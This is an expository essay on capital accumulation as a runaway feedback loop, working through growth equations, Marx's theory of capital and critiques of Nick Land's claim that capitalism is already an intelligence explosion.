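# Capital accumulation as a runaway feedback and as a forerunner of an intelligence explosion

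## The claim, and the arithmetic of growth that feeds on itself

Capital accumulation means putting part of an economy's output or profit back into production, so that the stock of capital grows. Economists use the word "capital" for the stock of produced things that help to produce others, such as machines and buildings. Karl Marx used it for value that its owner advances to get back more value. Under either definition, accumulation forms a loop. The owner of a cotton mill spends part of the mill's profit on better looms, which bring in a larger profit, and part of that buys still better looms.

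The English philosopher Nick Land (2017) argues in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* that this loop drives modern history, with commerce and industry forming a circuit in which they "mutually excite each other in a runaway process". Profit buys better machines, which make more profit, and Land claims that this process has now begun to build machines that can think, some of which help to design their successors. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine capability because AI does the research that improves AI. If Land is right, it would be a late stage of a process already under way in the age of steam.

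Almost all economists accept that firms reinvest their profits. The dispute is over whether this kind of feedback loop speeds up with each cycle, and whether AI continues the old loop or starts a new one.

### Four accounts of accelerating growth

In Land's capital-feedback account, reinvested profit and improving technology have formed a self-amplifying process for centuries. Machine intelligence carries that process further without needing a new mechanism.

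In the hyperbolic-growth account, ideas are the main cause of growth. A larger economy supports more people, more people have more ideas, and one person's use of an idea doesn't reduce anyone else's, so a good idea can raise output everywhere. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the economist David Roodman fitted a formula for this kind of growth to twelve thousand years of economic history.

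The economist Robin Hanson proposed the growth-mode account in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). It describes history as a few long periods, or modes, of roughly steady growth with rare jumps between them. The modes are hunting, farming and industry, and each of the later two grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson took this pattern as weak evidence that another mode could appear within a century, with an economy that doubles in days.

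According to the intelligence-explosion account, the decisive acceleration begins only when AI automates AI research. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could design one better than itself.

### Positive and negative feedback

When a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up the speaker's sound, the amplifier makes that sound louder, and the microphone picks up the louder sound. Within a moment, the room fills with a howl. This is positive feedback, a process whose output returns as an input and increases the next round of output. "Positive" here does not mean that the effect is good.

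A thermostat also takes its own output as an input, since it measures the temperature its heater has produced, but it uses the measurement to cancel the change. It turns the heating off when the room gets too warm and back on when the room cools. This negative feedback holds a system near one state. Land draws the same contrast between thermostats and steam engine governors, which keep things in place, and capitalism, which he sees as a positive feedback circuit.

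Two more facts about microphone feedback matter for economies. First, each trip around the loop takes time. Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that if the microphone were 30 metres from the speaker, the volume would step up about every tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to cross the gap. Second, the howl stops getting louder when the amplifier reaches its maximum power.

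### One equation, several kinds of growth

How violently a positive feedback runs depends on how strongly the size of a thing feeds back into its growth. Economists often write the relation like this:

dy/dt = k·y^r

Here y is the size of what is growing (an economy, a population, the capability of a machine), dy/dt is the amount it gains per year, k is a constant that sets the pace, and r is the strength of the feedback. When y doubles, the yearly gain is multiplied by 2^r, so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

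The table gives the total number of years a quantity starting at 1 takes to reach each size. The first doubling takes two years for every value of r.

| Size reached | r = 0 | r = ½ | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.8 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 14 | 8.8 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 30 | 14.5 | 8 | 3.75 |
| 32 | 62 | 22.5 | 10 | 3.875 |
| 1,024 | 2,046 | 150 | 20 | 3.996 |
| Infinity | never | never | never | 4 |

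When r = 0, the quantity gains the same amount every year and there is no feedback. When r is below 0, it gains less each year as it gets bigger. When r is between 0 and 1, the feedback is weak. The yearly gain rises, but more slowly than the quantity, so the percentage growth rate falls and each doubling takes longer than the last. When r = 1, the gain rises in proportion to the quantity, which gives exponential growth with a constant percentage rate and a fixed doubling time. When r is above 1, the percentage rate rises as the quantity grows. This is hyperbolic growth. In the last column, it is only a little faster than exponential growth for the first few years, but then it goes to infinity in a finite time.

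The exponential case causes the most confusion. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, and each doubling adds twice as many goods as the one before. If the growth comes from reinvestment, this is positive feedback, but the growth rate stays constant. Showing that profits buy machines that generate more profits therefore establishes feedback, but not that the growth rate rises. For that, r must be above 1, which reinvestment alone does not guarantee.

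The extra ingredient might be interaction between the parts of a system. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) recounts an observation by the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues that helps to explain why. If the populations of two islands each grow 2% a year, their combined population also grows 2% a year, whether or not the islanders ever meet. Exponential growth therefore needs no interaction. When r differs from 1, the growth rate depends on size, so the parts must be affecting each other. They get in each other's way if r is below 1 and help each other if it is above 1, as when people copy one another's inventions. Likewise, a thousand mills that each reinvest at the same rate grow no faster than one, so capital growth accelerates only if the mills make each other more productive.

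### Gross world product

World economic growth is usually measured by gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Roodman's series starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people times $400 each, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion, twice the level of 2000. Output therefore doubled between fifteen and sixteen times in about 12,000 years. At a constant growth rate, each doubling would have taken nearly 800 years, but the last took 19, so no single exponential fits the series.

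Estimates of output before about 1800 are uncertain. Most people lived close to subsistence, so output is mostly estimated from population, and the population figures are partly guesswork. McEvedy and Jones, whose population figures many scholars use, wrote in defense of their work that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Still, the acceleration is so large that even big errors in the early figures would not remove it.

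Roodman's preferred estimate, fitted to the whole series, amounts to an r of about 1.55, which means that each doubling takes roughly a third less time than the one before. *Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives a similar range of 1.5 to 1.75. These are averages over a very long history, and a different quantity over a shorter span can behave differently. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) examines total factor productivity, the part of output growth left over after growth in capital and labour. It finds strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity rises by constant amounts instead of constant percentages, which is the r = 0 column. Total output can still grow faster, since capital and labour grow too, but the finding is a problem for the view that technology is the part of the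 loop that speeds up.

### Why the formula reaches infinity, and why nothing else does

In the r = 2 column the first doubling takes 2 years, the next takes 1, then half a year, then a quarter. The times for infinitely many doublings, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, add up to 4 years, so y passes every finite size before the end of year four. The same date follows from the reciprocal 1/y, which falls by the same amount every year when r = 2, here by a quarter. It starts at 1 and reaches zero after four years. No finite y has a reciprocal of zero, so y has no finite value at that date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

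In this equation, any r above 1 leads to a singularity. With r = 1.1 and the same two-year first doubling, it comes after about 30 years. Ord shows that other formulas can grow faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity, so the singularity is partly a product of the choice of equation. In this one, the time left until the singularity is 1/((r − 1) × the current growth rate). An economy that grows 1% a year with r = 1.5 therefore has 200 years left, which is the figure AI Impacts gives.

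This infinity appeared early in work on AI. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), by the American computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, started from the fact that the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He supposed that once artificial researchers matched the human research community in size, the halving time would fall to two years, and that cheaper computing would then allow still more researchers. In his equations the research community becomes infinite for any positive rate of spending on machines. The rate affects only how long this takes, which ranged from under 5 years to more than 21 in the cases he worked out. Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, because such results usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations", and he settled for growth of at least a hundredfold.

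This growth must break down before the date, because the doublings become too short for anything real to keep up. In the r = 2 column the quantity reaches 1,024 about a day and a half before the date, and the next doubling takes 17 hours. The thirty-first takes less than a tenth of a second, which is too short to build a factory, train a researcher or ship a part. Robert Solow, whose growth model economists still teach, joked that it is one thing for a quantity to pass any bound eventually and quite another for it to do so "before Christmas". Roodman notes that the mathematics treats innovation as infinitely many tiny steps that spread round the globe at infinite speed, whereas real innovations take time to adopt. If each cycle of a feedback loop takes some minimum time, only a finite number of cycles can happen before a fixed date.

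The predicted dates also vary with the data and method used. Extrapolating from the world economy of roughly 0 to 500 CE, AI Impacts gets a singularity somewhere between 1700 and 2000. Data from 500 to 1000 CE give a date around 2100, and data from 1300 to 1950 give one in the later twentieth century. Some of those dates have already passed. A famous 1960 forecast, made for population and partly as a joke, gives November 2026. Roodman's fit has a median of 2047, and Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put theirs at 2052, give or take ten years. They read it as the point by which the system must change to "a qualitatively new behaviour". That seems the sensible reading. If the formula has described the past well, something it leaves out must take over before the date, and we can't tell from the formula whether that will be a levelling-off,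 a collapse or a new way of growing.

### The foot of an S-curve

The commonest thing for a formula to leave out is a ceiling. Suppose y grows exponentially but a drag grows along with it:

dy/dt = k·y − k·y²/K

K is the ceiling, the size at which the drag cancels the growth. When y is a hundredth of K, the percentage growth rate is only 1% lower than a pure exponential's, a difference no real measurement of an economy would detect. At half of K, the growth rate is half the exponential's. After that the curve flattens, and the whole path looks like a stretched S. Early data from such a process can fit an exponential closely and still contain almost no information about where the ceiling is.

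Growth that starts out hyperbolic can level off in the same way, and Ord thinks this would probably happen in any real intelligence explosion. How reassuring that is depends on the height of the ceiling. In the r = 2 column, if the ceiling is at 4, the formula fails at least a year before its date, after two doublings at most. If the ceiling is at a million, the formula can stay close to the truth until a few hours before the date, by which time the quantity has grown ten-thousandfold.

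## Marx's account of capital as value that expands itself

Land's picture of an economy that feeds on its own output owes a great deal to Karl Marx. Land belongs to a current of thought called accelerationism. *A Marxist heresy?*, a review of two books on accelerationism, finds general agreement that it began with Marx, although Land's own writing tends to obscure the debt. Marx developed the idea in the three volumes of *Capital* and the notebooks behind them. He asked how this feedback loop keeps going, how fast it runs and whether anyone controls it, and some of his answers don't fit Land's account.

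### Buying in order to sell

Suppose a farmer sells some corn for £3 and spends the £3 on clothes. Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, writes this as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity. The farmer sells in order to buy, and the exchange ends when he has the clothes. He can sell more corn next year, but how much he sells depends on needs that come from outside the market.

Now suppose a merchant spends £100 on 2,000 pounds of cotton and resells it for £110. The order is now M–C–M, with money first and last. Since one sum of money differs from another only in amount, the merchant can gain only by ending up with more. If he got back only his £100, he would have done better to keep it at home. Marx therefore writes the circuit as M–C–M′, where M′ is the original sum plus an increment. In his sense, money becomes capital only by going through this circuit.

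Nothing in the merchant's circuit gives him a reason to stop. £110 is still a limited sum, and his reason for turning £100 into £110 applies equally to turning £110 into £121. The money stops being capital if he spends it on dinners, and it doesn't grow if he locks it in a chest. Marx concludes that "the circulation of capital has therefore no limits". He found a forerunner in Aristotle, who distinguished running a household, which requires only a limited amount of wealth, from making money, which has no such limit.

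Marx's phrase "no limits" describes the aim of capital's circulation, not its speed. In the growth equation dy/dt = k·y^r, a process with no end point could have any value of r, even one below 1.

### Where the extra £10 comes from

The merchant could have made his £10 by outwitting the seller or the buyer, but then somebody else would have lost £10. Heinrich, in *An Introduction to the Three Volumes of Karl Marx's Capital*, compares this kind of gain to theft, which only moves value from one person to another. Marx wanted an explanation that would still work if every commodity sold for what it was worth.

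Marx held that the value of a commodity depends on the labour time that society normally needs to make it. An employer buys a worker's labour-power, the capacity to work for a day, and its value is the cost of keeping the worker and the worker's family alive. A day's work can produce more value than that. In Heinrich's example, a worker on an eight-hour day replaces the value of the wage in three hours and spends the other five producing value for the employer. Marx calls the value from those five hours surplus value, and it turns M into M′. He calls the arrangement exploitation even though the employer has not cheated and has paid the full value of the worker's labour-power.

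Marx divides the employer's outlay into two parts. Materials and machines are constant capital, c, because they only pass their own value on to the product. Wages are variable capital, v, because workers produce a surplus, s, beyond the value of their wages. The rate of surplus value is s/v. The rate of profit, which the employer watches, is s/(c + v).

In *Capital Volume II* the circuit has production in the middle. The capitalist buys materials and labour-power, uses them to make goods worth more than they cost, and sells the goods. Each round takes time. A firm that makes a 10% profit per round and reinvests all of it grows 10% a year with one round a year and 46% with four. Better transport can shorten the rounds and so raise the growth rate, but once the rounds stop getting shorter, growth is exponential again.

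Most economists today reject the labour theory of value. The loop doesn't depend on it, since a firm can reinvest its profit whatever the profit's source. Marx's reason for expecting the loop to slow down is harder to defend without the theory.

### Why the owner keeps reinvesting

A mill owner could take the surplus and retire. Marx thought some would, but he also thought that an owner who wants to stay in business has little choice except to reinvest it. Heinrich stresses that the reason is competition, not greed. An owner who doesn't modernize will soon be bankrupt, because rivals will modernize.

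Suppose cloth sells for 13 pence a yard and every mill spends 12 pence a yard to make it. One owner installs a loom that cuts the cost to 10 pence and earns 3 pence a yard while the others earn 1. The others buy the same loom, and competition pushes the price down to 11 pence. The first owner's extra profit disappears, and any mill still using the old loom now loses a penny on every yard. Every owner has to find the next improvement and pay for it out of profit.

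Marx calls the capitalist "capital personified", someone who has made the expansion of value his own aim. Heinrich points out that this covers salaried managers as well as owners, since both direct a sum of value toward that aim. Replacing one manager with another should leave the firm's behaviour much the same, because the successor faces the same rivals.

The system also has a negative feedback, which Marx describes in his chapter on the general law of accumulation. If firms expand without changing their methods, they need more workers, and wages rise. Higher wages cut into profit, so accumulation slows, demand for workers weakens and wages fall back. Mechanization holds wages down more thoroughly, because machines replace some workers and the unemployed compete with those who still have jobs. By limiting wages, this feedback keeps accumulation going.

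### Ten per cent a year, then five

Suppose an owner invests a capital of 100, spending 80 on means of production and 20 on wages, and the whole sum turns over once a year. Workers produce a surplus equal to their wages, or 20. The owner consumes half and reinvests the rest, so next year's capital is 110. Now suppose mechanization shifts the split to 90 and 10, with the surplus still equal to wages.

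| | Less mechanized | More mechanized |
|---|---|---|
| Means of production (c) | 80 | 90 |
| Wages (v) | 20 | 10 |
| Surplus (s) | 20 | 10 |
| Rate of profit | 20% | 10% |
| Reinvested | 10 | 5 |
| Growth per year | 10% | 5% |
| Years to double | 7.3 | 14.2 |
| Capital after 20 years | 673 | 265 |

As long as the split, the rate of surplus value and the reinvested share stay fixed, growth in either column is exponential. Reinvesting the whole surplus would double the growth rate, but growth would still be exponential. In Marx's own example, from the chapter on turning surplus value into capital, a cotton capital of £10,000, four-fifths of it in means of production, yields £2,000 in surplus value. Reinvested at the same 20% return, the £2,000 yields £400, which in turn yields £80. The arithmetic also assumes that firms can always hire more workers. Without them, reinvestment runs into diminishing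 returns.

But Marx expected wages to become a smaller and smaller part of the outlay, because competition makes firms mechanize. Suppose the wage bill grows only with the square root of the capital. When the capital quadruples from 100 to 400, wages double from 20 to 40, the split goes from 80:20 to 90:10, and annual growth falls from 10% to 5%. This is the r = ½ case of the growth equation. The quadrupling takes 20 years, while a capital growing at a steady 10% would multiply nearly sevenfold in that time.

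The yearly addition to the capital has nevertheless doubled, from 10 to 20. This helps explain a passage in volume 3 that can look contradictory, where Marx treats accelerating accumulation and a falling rate of profit as two sides of one process. He also thought that accumulation and rising productivity spur each other on, which resembles Land's view. In Marx's arithmetic, though, more capital is added each year while the percentage rate declines, so the loop is exponential at best and slows itself down.

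### Does the rate of profit have to fall?

Marx argued that a falling rate of profit slows accumulation. In his account, the rate falls because firms keep replacing workers with machines, which yield no surplus value. The British Marxist Chris Harman describes this fall as a direct result of the way growth takes place under capitalism.

Machines also make workers more productive, so the surplus from each worker rises. In the mechanized column, a surplus of 20 from the 10 spent on wages would restore the 20% rate. Marx knew this, but he argued that the length of the working day limits how much surplus each worker can produce. Two workers on twelve-hour days work 24 hours in total, so even if they lived on nothing, they could not match the 48 surplus hours from 24 workers who each give two.

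His answer isn't decisive. The rate of profit depends on how much capital goes with those two workers, and the productivity that makes them so few also makes their machines cheaper. Marx lists cheaper machinery among the counteracting causes, along with harder work, lower wages and foreign trade, but he doesn't prove that the rate must fall despite them. A critique of Heinrich on MR Online lists the law's indeterminacy among his objections. *The Unmaking of Marx's Capital* replies that Heinrich misreads the law, which it takes as an explanation of what does happen and not as a forecast of what must. On that reading, the law no longer guarantees a brake on accumulation. Heinrich (2016), in *"Capital" after MEGA*, also argues from the manuscripts that in the 1870s Marx came to question what he had written about the falling rate in 1864–65.

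The Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio raised a more damaging problem in 1961. He proved that if real wages stay the same and firms adopt only methods that cut their costs at current prices, the general rate of profit cannot fall once competition has settled the new prices. An economy that produces only corn shows why. Farmers lay out corn as seed and wages, and they harvest corn.

| | Old method | New method, same wage | New method, higher wage |
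|---|---|---|---|
| Seed (tons) | 80 | 88 | 88 |
| Workers | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Wage per worker (tons) | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Total outlay (tons) | 100 | 98 | 104 |
| Harvest (tons) | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Rate of profit | 20% | 22.4% | 15.4% |

The new method uses more seed and half as many workers, which is the change that worried Marx. But farmers adopt it because it produces the same harvest more cheaply, which leaves more profit. The rate of profit falls only in the last column, where workers have won a higher wage, and at that wage the old method would have earned only 7%. So in Okishio's setting, mechanization does not reduce the rate of profit, though rising wages can.

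Defenders of Marx such as the economist Andrew Kliman object that the theorem values seed and harvest at the same prices, although the farmer buys the seed months before selling the harvest. Suppose each worker adds £1 of value, which makes corn worth 50p a ton under the old method. A farmer who switches pays £49 for 98 tons of seed and wages. The seed passes on £44 of value to the harvest and the ten workers add £10, so the harvest sells for £54. The farmer's profit is 10% in money but 22% in corn. If no further improvements arrive, the money figure rises towards the corn figure, but a steady stream of improvements can hold it down. The money profit matters to a farmer with debts, while the speed at which the economy can physically grow depends on the corn profit.

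Okishio removes much of Marx's brake, at least for physical growth, but the loop doesn't necessarily run away. Farmers who reinvest under the old method earn 20% every year, and the rate rises only when someone finds a better method. Competition gives them a motive to look for one, but Marx offers no reason to think that a larger capital finds improvements so much faster that r exceeds 1.

### The "automatic subject"

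Land also needs capital to be something like an agent, and Marx's language supports him much more here. In the chapter on M–C–M′, Marx writes that value passes from money into commodities and back without getting lost, and thereby turns into an *automatisches Subjekt*. A 1928 German edition, *Der Produktionsprozeß des Kapitals*, adds a bracketed gloss meaning "a being with its own motion". For most of a century, the standard English version was Samuel Moore and Edward Aveling's translation, edited by Friedrich Engels, in which value "assumes an automatically active character". Ben Fowkes's 1976 translation has "automatic subject". Someone reading Marx in English before 1976 could easily have missed that he had called capital a subject.

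The German text also has *Selbstverwertung*, which Moore and Aveling translate as "automatic expansion" and later writers as "self-valorization". Self-valorizing value increases itself by going round the circuit. Marx writes that it has the "occult quality" of adding value to itself and that it lays golden eggs. This should be read as a joke, because he goes on to trace the eggs to the unpaid hours of workers. Heinrich compares the illusion that value grows by itself to the bank slogan "let your money work for you".

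Scholars disagree about how much of this to take literally. Bensch, in *Zum "Automatischen Subjekt"*, insists that Marx's choice of words is not accidental, metaphorical or ironic. Earlier ruling classes consumed the surplus as food, luxuries and display. Under capitalism, much of it takes the form of new means of production, such as semiconductor production lines, which nobody can personally consume. Capital can preserve itself only by growing, so on Bensch's reading the purpose of production lies outside the people who do it.

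Moishe Postone, in *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993), also takes the word "Subject" seriously. Hegel had described history as the work of a Subject that develops through its own activity, and many Marxists gave that role to the working class. Postone gives it to capital, which he describes as social relations that have a direction of their own but no mind. The philosopher Christopher Arthur finds the logic of Hegel's self-developing Idea in the forms of money and capital. He thinks this logic comes to control production, though never completely, because workers can resist.

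Heinrich treats Marx's phrase "automatic subject" as a deliberate paradox, because an automaton is lifeless whereas a subject determines what happens. He resolves it by arguing that people who follow the logic of their position, by buying low, selling high and reinvesting, reproduce the conditions that make it sensible for everyone else to do the same.

Others think that the literal reading accepts the illusion Marx was attacking. Bonefeld (1995), in *Capital as subject and the existence of labor*, argues that anyone who starts with capital as a ready-made actor can study how capital produces but no longer asks how people produce capital. He regards capital as a form of human labour that confronts the people who do the labour as an alien power. Sommer and Wolf, in *Kapital kao "automatski subjekt" i jedinstvo prikaza i kritike*, report a similar view from Jürgen Behre and Nadja Rakowitz,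 for whom Marx explains the "automatic subject" in order to dissolve it. Micaloni (2024), in *Automatic subject*, describes the analogy as a widely shared assumption in recent critical work, which would put these critics in something of a minority.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bonefeld doesn't deny that capital confronts people as a power they do not control, and Postone doesn't think capital has intentions. They differ over whether that power could outlast the human relations that make it up. Bonefeld holds that it could not, and Marx's text supports him at least in part, because the circuit it describes needs people who own means of production and people who must sell their labour-power.

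For Marx, capital is therefore autonomous in the sense that no participant chose the goal of endless expansion, and none can abandon it and stay in business. Marx often calls the resulting patterns laws of nature. *Notes on the Translation of Some Specialist Marxist Terms* (Fineschi, 2026) explains that Marx generally means mechanisms that operate under given conditions whatever the individuals involved want. A traffic jam is autonomous in this sense. Marx does not claim that capital perceives anything, makes plans or solves problems. He describes the capitalist as capital "endowed with consciousness and a will", but that consciousness is the capitalist's own.

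### Machines and the general intellect

Marx comes closest to machine intelligence in the *Grundrisse*, notebooks he wrote in 1857–58 and never published. In the passage known as the "Fragment on Machines", he describes how the worker's hand tool develops into an automatic system of machinery. In the automatic factory, the machine has the skill that a craftsman used to guide his tool, and the worker watches over the machine and steps in when something goes wrong. The factory's output depends less on the hours people work than on the state of science and how well industry applies it. Marx calls this accumulated social knowledge the "general intellect".

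In Marx's account, the knowledge built into machines comes from people. He describes machines as organs of the human brain, made by human hands, so the factory contains the results of thinking that people did elsewhere. A factory without engineers and scientists would keep its existing methods, because nothing in it could invent the next machine. The intelligence-explosion account depends on machines that can design their own successors.

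Marx also expected this development to end capitalism. He argued that firms cut labour time as far as they can, even though labour time is the measure and source of the value they seek. As machines took over the work, he thought, production for exchange value would break down and leave people with free time to develop themselves. *A Marxist heresy?* quotes a line from the same notebooks in which Marx calls capital "a mere point of transition". The later Land drops any future beyond capitalism, which is what made the acceleration worthwhile in Marx's argument.

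The corn economy shows how far apart the two positions are. Suppose robots do all the work, sow 90 tons and harvest 120. Measured in tons, the farm grows by a third with every harvest. But there are no wages, so v is zero, and on Marx's definitions s is also zero, because machines only pass on value. The corn therefore has no value, the M–C–M′ circuit has nothing to expand, and capital in Marx's sense no longer exists.

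## Nick Land's argument that capitalism is already an intelligence explosion

In Marx's account, the circuit of capital stops when robots do all the work. Nick Land thinks this is roughly when it starts in earnest, because he doesn't tie capital to human labour. He sees capital as the self-amplifying process itself, and people as only one of the things that can keep it running.

Land makes this argument most fully in *Teleoplexy* (2014), a dense essay in twenty-one numbered paragraphs that Mackay and Avanessian published in *#ACCELERATE#*, their anthology of accelerationist writing. His 2017 introduction to accelerationism gives a shorter version. His blog Xenosystems adds an argument about the goals of intelligent systems. *A Primer on Neo-Reaction*, published in First Things, dates most of the blog's posts to 2013–2016. Land is notorious for his far-right politics and for the feverish essays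 he wrote in the 1990s, but one can judge the argument separately from both.

### The fisherman's net

In *Teleoplexy*, Land uses "acceleration" to mean "the time-structure of capital accumulation". He takes the idea from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who described capitalist production as roundabout, meaning that people get more in the end by pursuing what they want indirectly.

Suppose a fisherman catches ten fish a day with his hands, eats eight and dries the other two. After twenty days he has forty dried fish, enough to live on for the five days it takes him to make a net. After these twenty-five days of living as frugally as he could, he catches thirty fish a day with the net, three times as many as before.

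The fisherman's saving sounds like economics and his toolmaking sounds like technology, but he needed the dried fish to have time to make the net, and he dried the fish only to get the net. Land calls such a process "techonomic" because the saving and the invention are parts of one activity. In a passage from his later *Crypto-Current*, quoted in 421's *Nick Land*, he applies the word to Bitcoin. People run Bitcoin's computers to earn coins, and the calculations they do to earn them keep the system going.

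The fisherman made his net to catch fish. But once he competes in a market with hundreds of others, where anyone who stops improving his gear goes out of business, he spends more and more of his catch on gear, and he eats so that he can keep making it. Philosophers call explanation by purpose teleology, and Land coins "teleoplexy" for purpose that has become tangled like this, with the means of production becoming its ends. Critics of modern life have long complained about this reversal, and Land accepts their description of it but doesn't share their objection.

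He also uses "teleoplexy" for a quantity that behaves like temperature. Mixing two cups of water at 50 degrees gives you more water at the same temperature, and in the same way a bigger economy need not be more teleoplexic. Land associates the quantity with complexity, connectivity and efficiency, and calls it "indistinguishable from intelligence".

Land uses prices to measure it. Neon Vagabond's *Marx and the Austrian School* traces this idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who saw the market as a distributed system for processing information. When a tin mine floods, the price of tin rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, though few of them know why. Land is especially interested in prices that depend on the future. Investors value a company by guessing at its later profits, so a firm with nothing to sell can raise enough money to hire a thousand engineers. In *Teleoplexy*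 he describes the whole system as using computerized financial markets to work on the question "How much is the world worth?" He thinks that if the answers became good enough, prices would steer capital into machines that copy and improve themselves, leading to an "escape into intelligence explosion".

### Four premises

Land never sets the argument out step by step, but it comes down to four premises.

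1. Commerce and industry excite each other in a positive feedback.
2. As this circuit closes, it becomes more autonomous.
3. What the circuit amplifies is intelligence.
4. Machine intelligence is the same process completed, and not a new one.

If all four are true, the intelligence explosion began with capitalism, and AI research is its latest stage.

### Does mutual excitation mean acceleration?

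Hardly anyone disputes that commerce and industry stimulate each other, but Land concludes more from this than feedback alone supports. He writes in *Teleoplexy* that "acceleration is normal behavior" in any circuit driven by its own output, and that feedback processes are always either explosions or traps.

Land is right if "acceleration" means only that the yearly gain keeps rising. But an explosion requires r to be above 1 in the growth equation, so growth with r = ½ is not an explosion, and it is not a trap either.

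Whether the fisherman's loop speeds up depends on something outside it, how hard the next improvement is. Suppose a boat would triple his catch again, to ninety. If it takes five days to build, like the net, he can save enough fish in two days and be out in his boat within a week. If it takes fifty-five days to build, he must first save for twenty days, so the round takes seventy-five days, three times as long as the first, even though he reinvests in both cases.

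Land might reply that commerce and industry excite each other, and that this is stronger than a single loop. It can be, depending on how each affects the other's growth. Suppose industry gains 9% of the size of commerce each year, and commerce gains 4% of the size of industry. Both settle down to growing 6% a year, the square root of 9% times 4%, so the pair grows exponentially like a single loop. Suppose instead that the size of each sets the other's percentage growth rate, so that doubling the volume of trade doubles industry's percentage growth rate. If the two are equal in size, each then grows in proportion to its own square, which is the r = 2 case. Land's phrase about mutual excitation fits both systems, and he offers no evidence about which one the economy resembles.

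He also thinks much of the output is not fed back into the loop. In an exchange with the Melbourne philosopher Vincent Lê, which Lê published as *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Land complains that societies treat capitalism as a goose and spend its golden eggs on other projects. As in Marx's arithmetic, spending a constant share would slow the loop without changing its type of growth. If societies spend a larger share as they get richer, the percentage growth rate falls.

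### What the circuit still needs from people

Land writes that the circuit "exhibits ever greater autonomy, or automation" as it closes, that is, as it needs less and less from outside itself. He says that this is only what "positive feedback" already means. But positive feedback is not enough to support his claim that mankind is capital's "temporary host, not its master". A forest fire is a positive feedback that nobody has to keep lighting, and it still stops at a river. Nor is it enough that capitalists can't steer the system, which Marx had already described. Land's claim requires that the circuit could carry on even if people collectively tried to stop it.

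Every factory has an owner whose claim the courts and police will enforce. In *Teleoplexy*, Land answers that our legal ideas are out of date. The law already recognizes corporations as persons, so software could take over running a business while its shareholders stayed the same. Even then, the shareholders could still sell the business and the state could still close it.

Land concedes most of this in conversation with Lê. He borrows a distinction from the American blogger Curtis Yarvin. Ordinary property, such as a share or a bank balance, exists because a political authority permits it. "Sovereign property" would need no permission, because its holder could defend it as a state defends its territory. Land insists that no theory of capitalism is realistic until it explains how capital could protect itself politically. No company can do so today, so by his own standard the circuit hasn't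 closed.

His answer is that states compete. He says capitalism started in northern Italy because the city-states couldn't agree on anything, so a military engineer turned away by one city could sell his idea to its rival. A ruler who suppressed a useful invention would lose to one who didn't. This explains well why capitalism has been so hard to stop, but it makes capital's independence depend on political division, which the loop of profit and machinery does not itself produce. Land recognizes this danger. He says China was superb at preventing capitalism for centuries, and he expects that a China without rivals might contain it again. *Teleoplexy* also allows that some institution might abort the process in the name of "friendly AI".

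In *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a polemic published by Triple Ampersand, the philosopher Reza Negarestani criticizes Land's view of competition. Selection always takes place in some environment, he argues, and people partly build that environment. In a market, for example, patent terms and safety rules help determine which firms survive, and a parliament can change both. Negarestani accuses Land of mistaking one crude, local form of selection for reality itself.

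The circuit also depends on customers. Land points out that some of what statisticians record as consumption is really accumulation, since a household that buys a computer or a 3D printer has acquired productive equipment. He could add that food and rent keep workers able to work. Neither point accounts for spending on a cruise or a wedding. In most countries households still buy more than half of what the economy produces, and people in rich countries consume far more than they need to stay fit for work. A large part of the output therefore still serves purposes that people bring from outside the circuit.

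### Measuring intelligence by prices

Asset prices are at best a very poor measure of the intelligence of capital. A business that will earn £10 million a year for ever is worth £200 million to investors who want a 5% return. If they accept 2.5%, it is worth £400 million, though the business has not changed. A monopoly or a bubble can also raise a firm's price.

Land foresees some of this, writing that the valuation would have to correct for changes in the value of money and discount forecasts for their uncertainty. But those corrections require some other way to tell how intelligent the economy is, and Land provides none. He instead calls the evaluation "a research program which teleoplexy itself undertakes", which leaves the rest of us with nothing to check.

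Financial markets may also be a poor guide to whether capital as a whole is accelerating. Non's *Nick Land's Teleoplexia and Capital* argues that a falling rate of profit slows capital as a whole while computers speed up finance, and that finance creates the modern image of acceleration. This objection does not depend on a falling rate of profit, because traders can exchange shares a thousand times faster while the firms that issued them invent at the same pace as before.

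Some sympathetic readers doubt that "intelligence" is the right word. In *Capitalism as Singularity*, Lê reissued a 2023 interview in which he argued that the technological singularity has already happened. One reader agreed with almost all of it but asked why Lê should keep talking about intelligence. Natural selection keeps the organisms that work, and people write down the methods that work. Both can reach very clever solutions through repetition, without anything like a mind behind the whole process.

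Land could drop the word "intelligence" without much loss and say that the economy amplifies the ability to solve problems, but his argument would still need that ability to improve. A market that allocates tin efficiently is solving a hard problem, but it may have solved the same problem equally well a century ago. In an intelligence explosion, the search for better methods must itself get better as a result of what it finds, and Hayek's account of prices doesn't show that this happens.

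### Is AI the same process?

*Akseleracijos ekstazė* (Tuomas, 2022), a critical study of Land's idea of capital, cites a video interview in which Land says that capitalism and artificial intelligence are the same process. His enthusiasm for the current AI boom fits this view. Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* describes a visit to San Francisco during which Land was especially taken with a chief data officer who was working as hard as he could to replace himself with AI. This presumably appealed to Land because the company was spending its money to remove a human from its operations.

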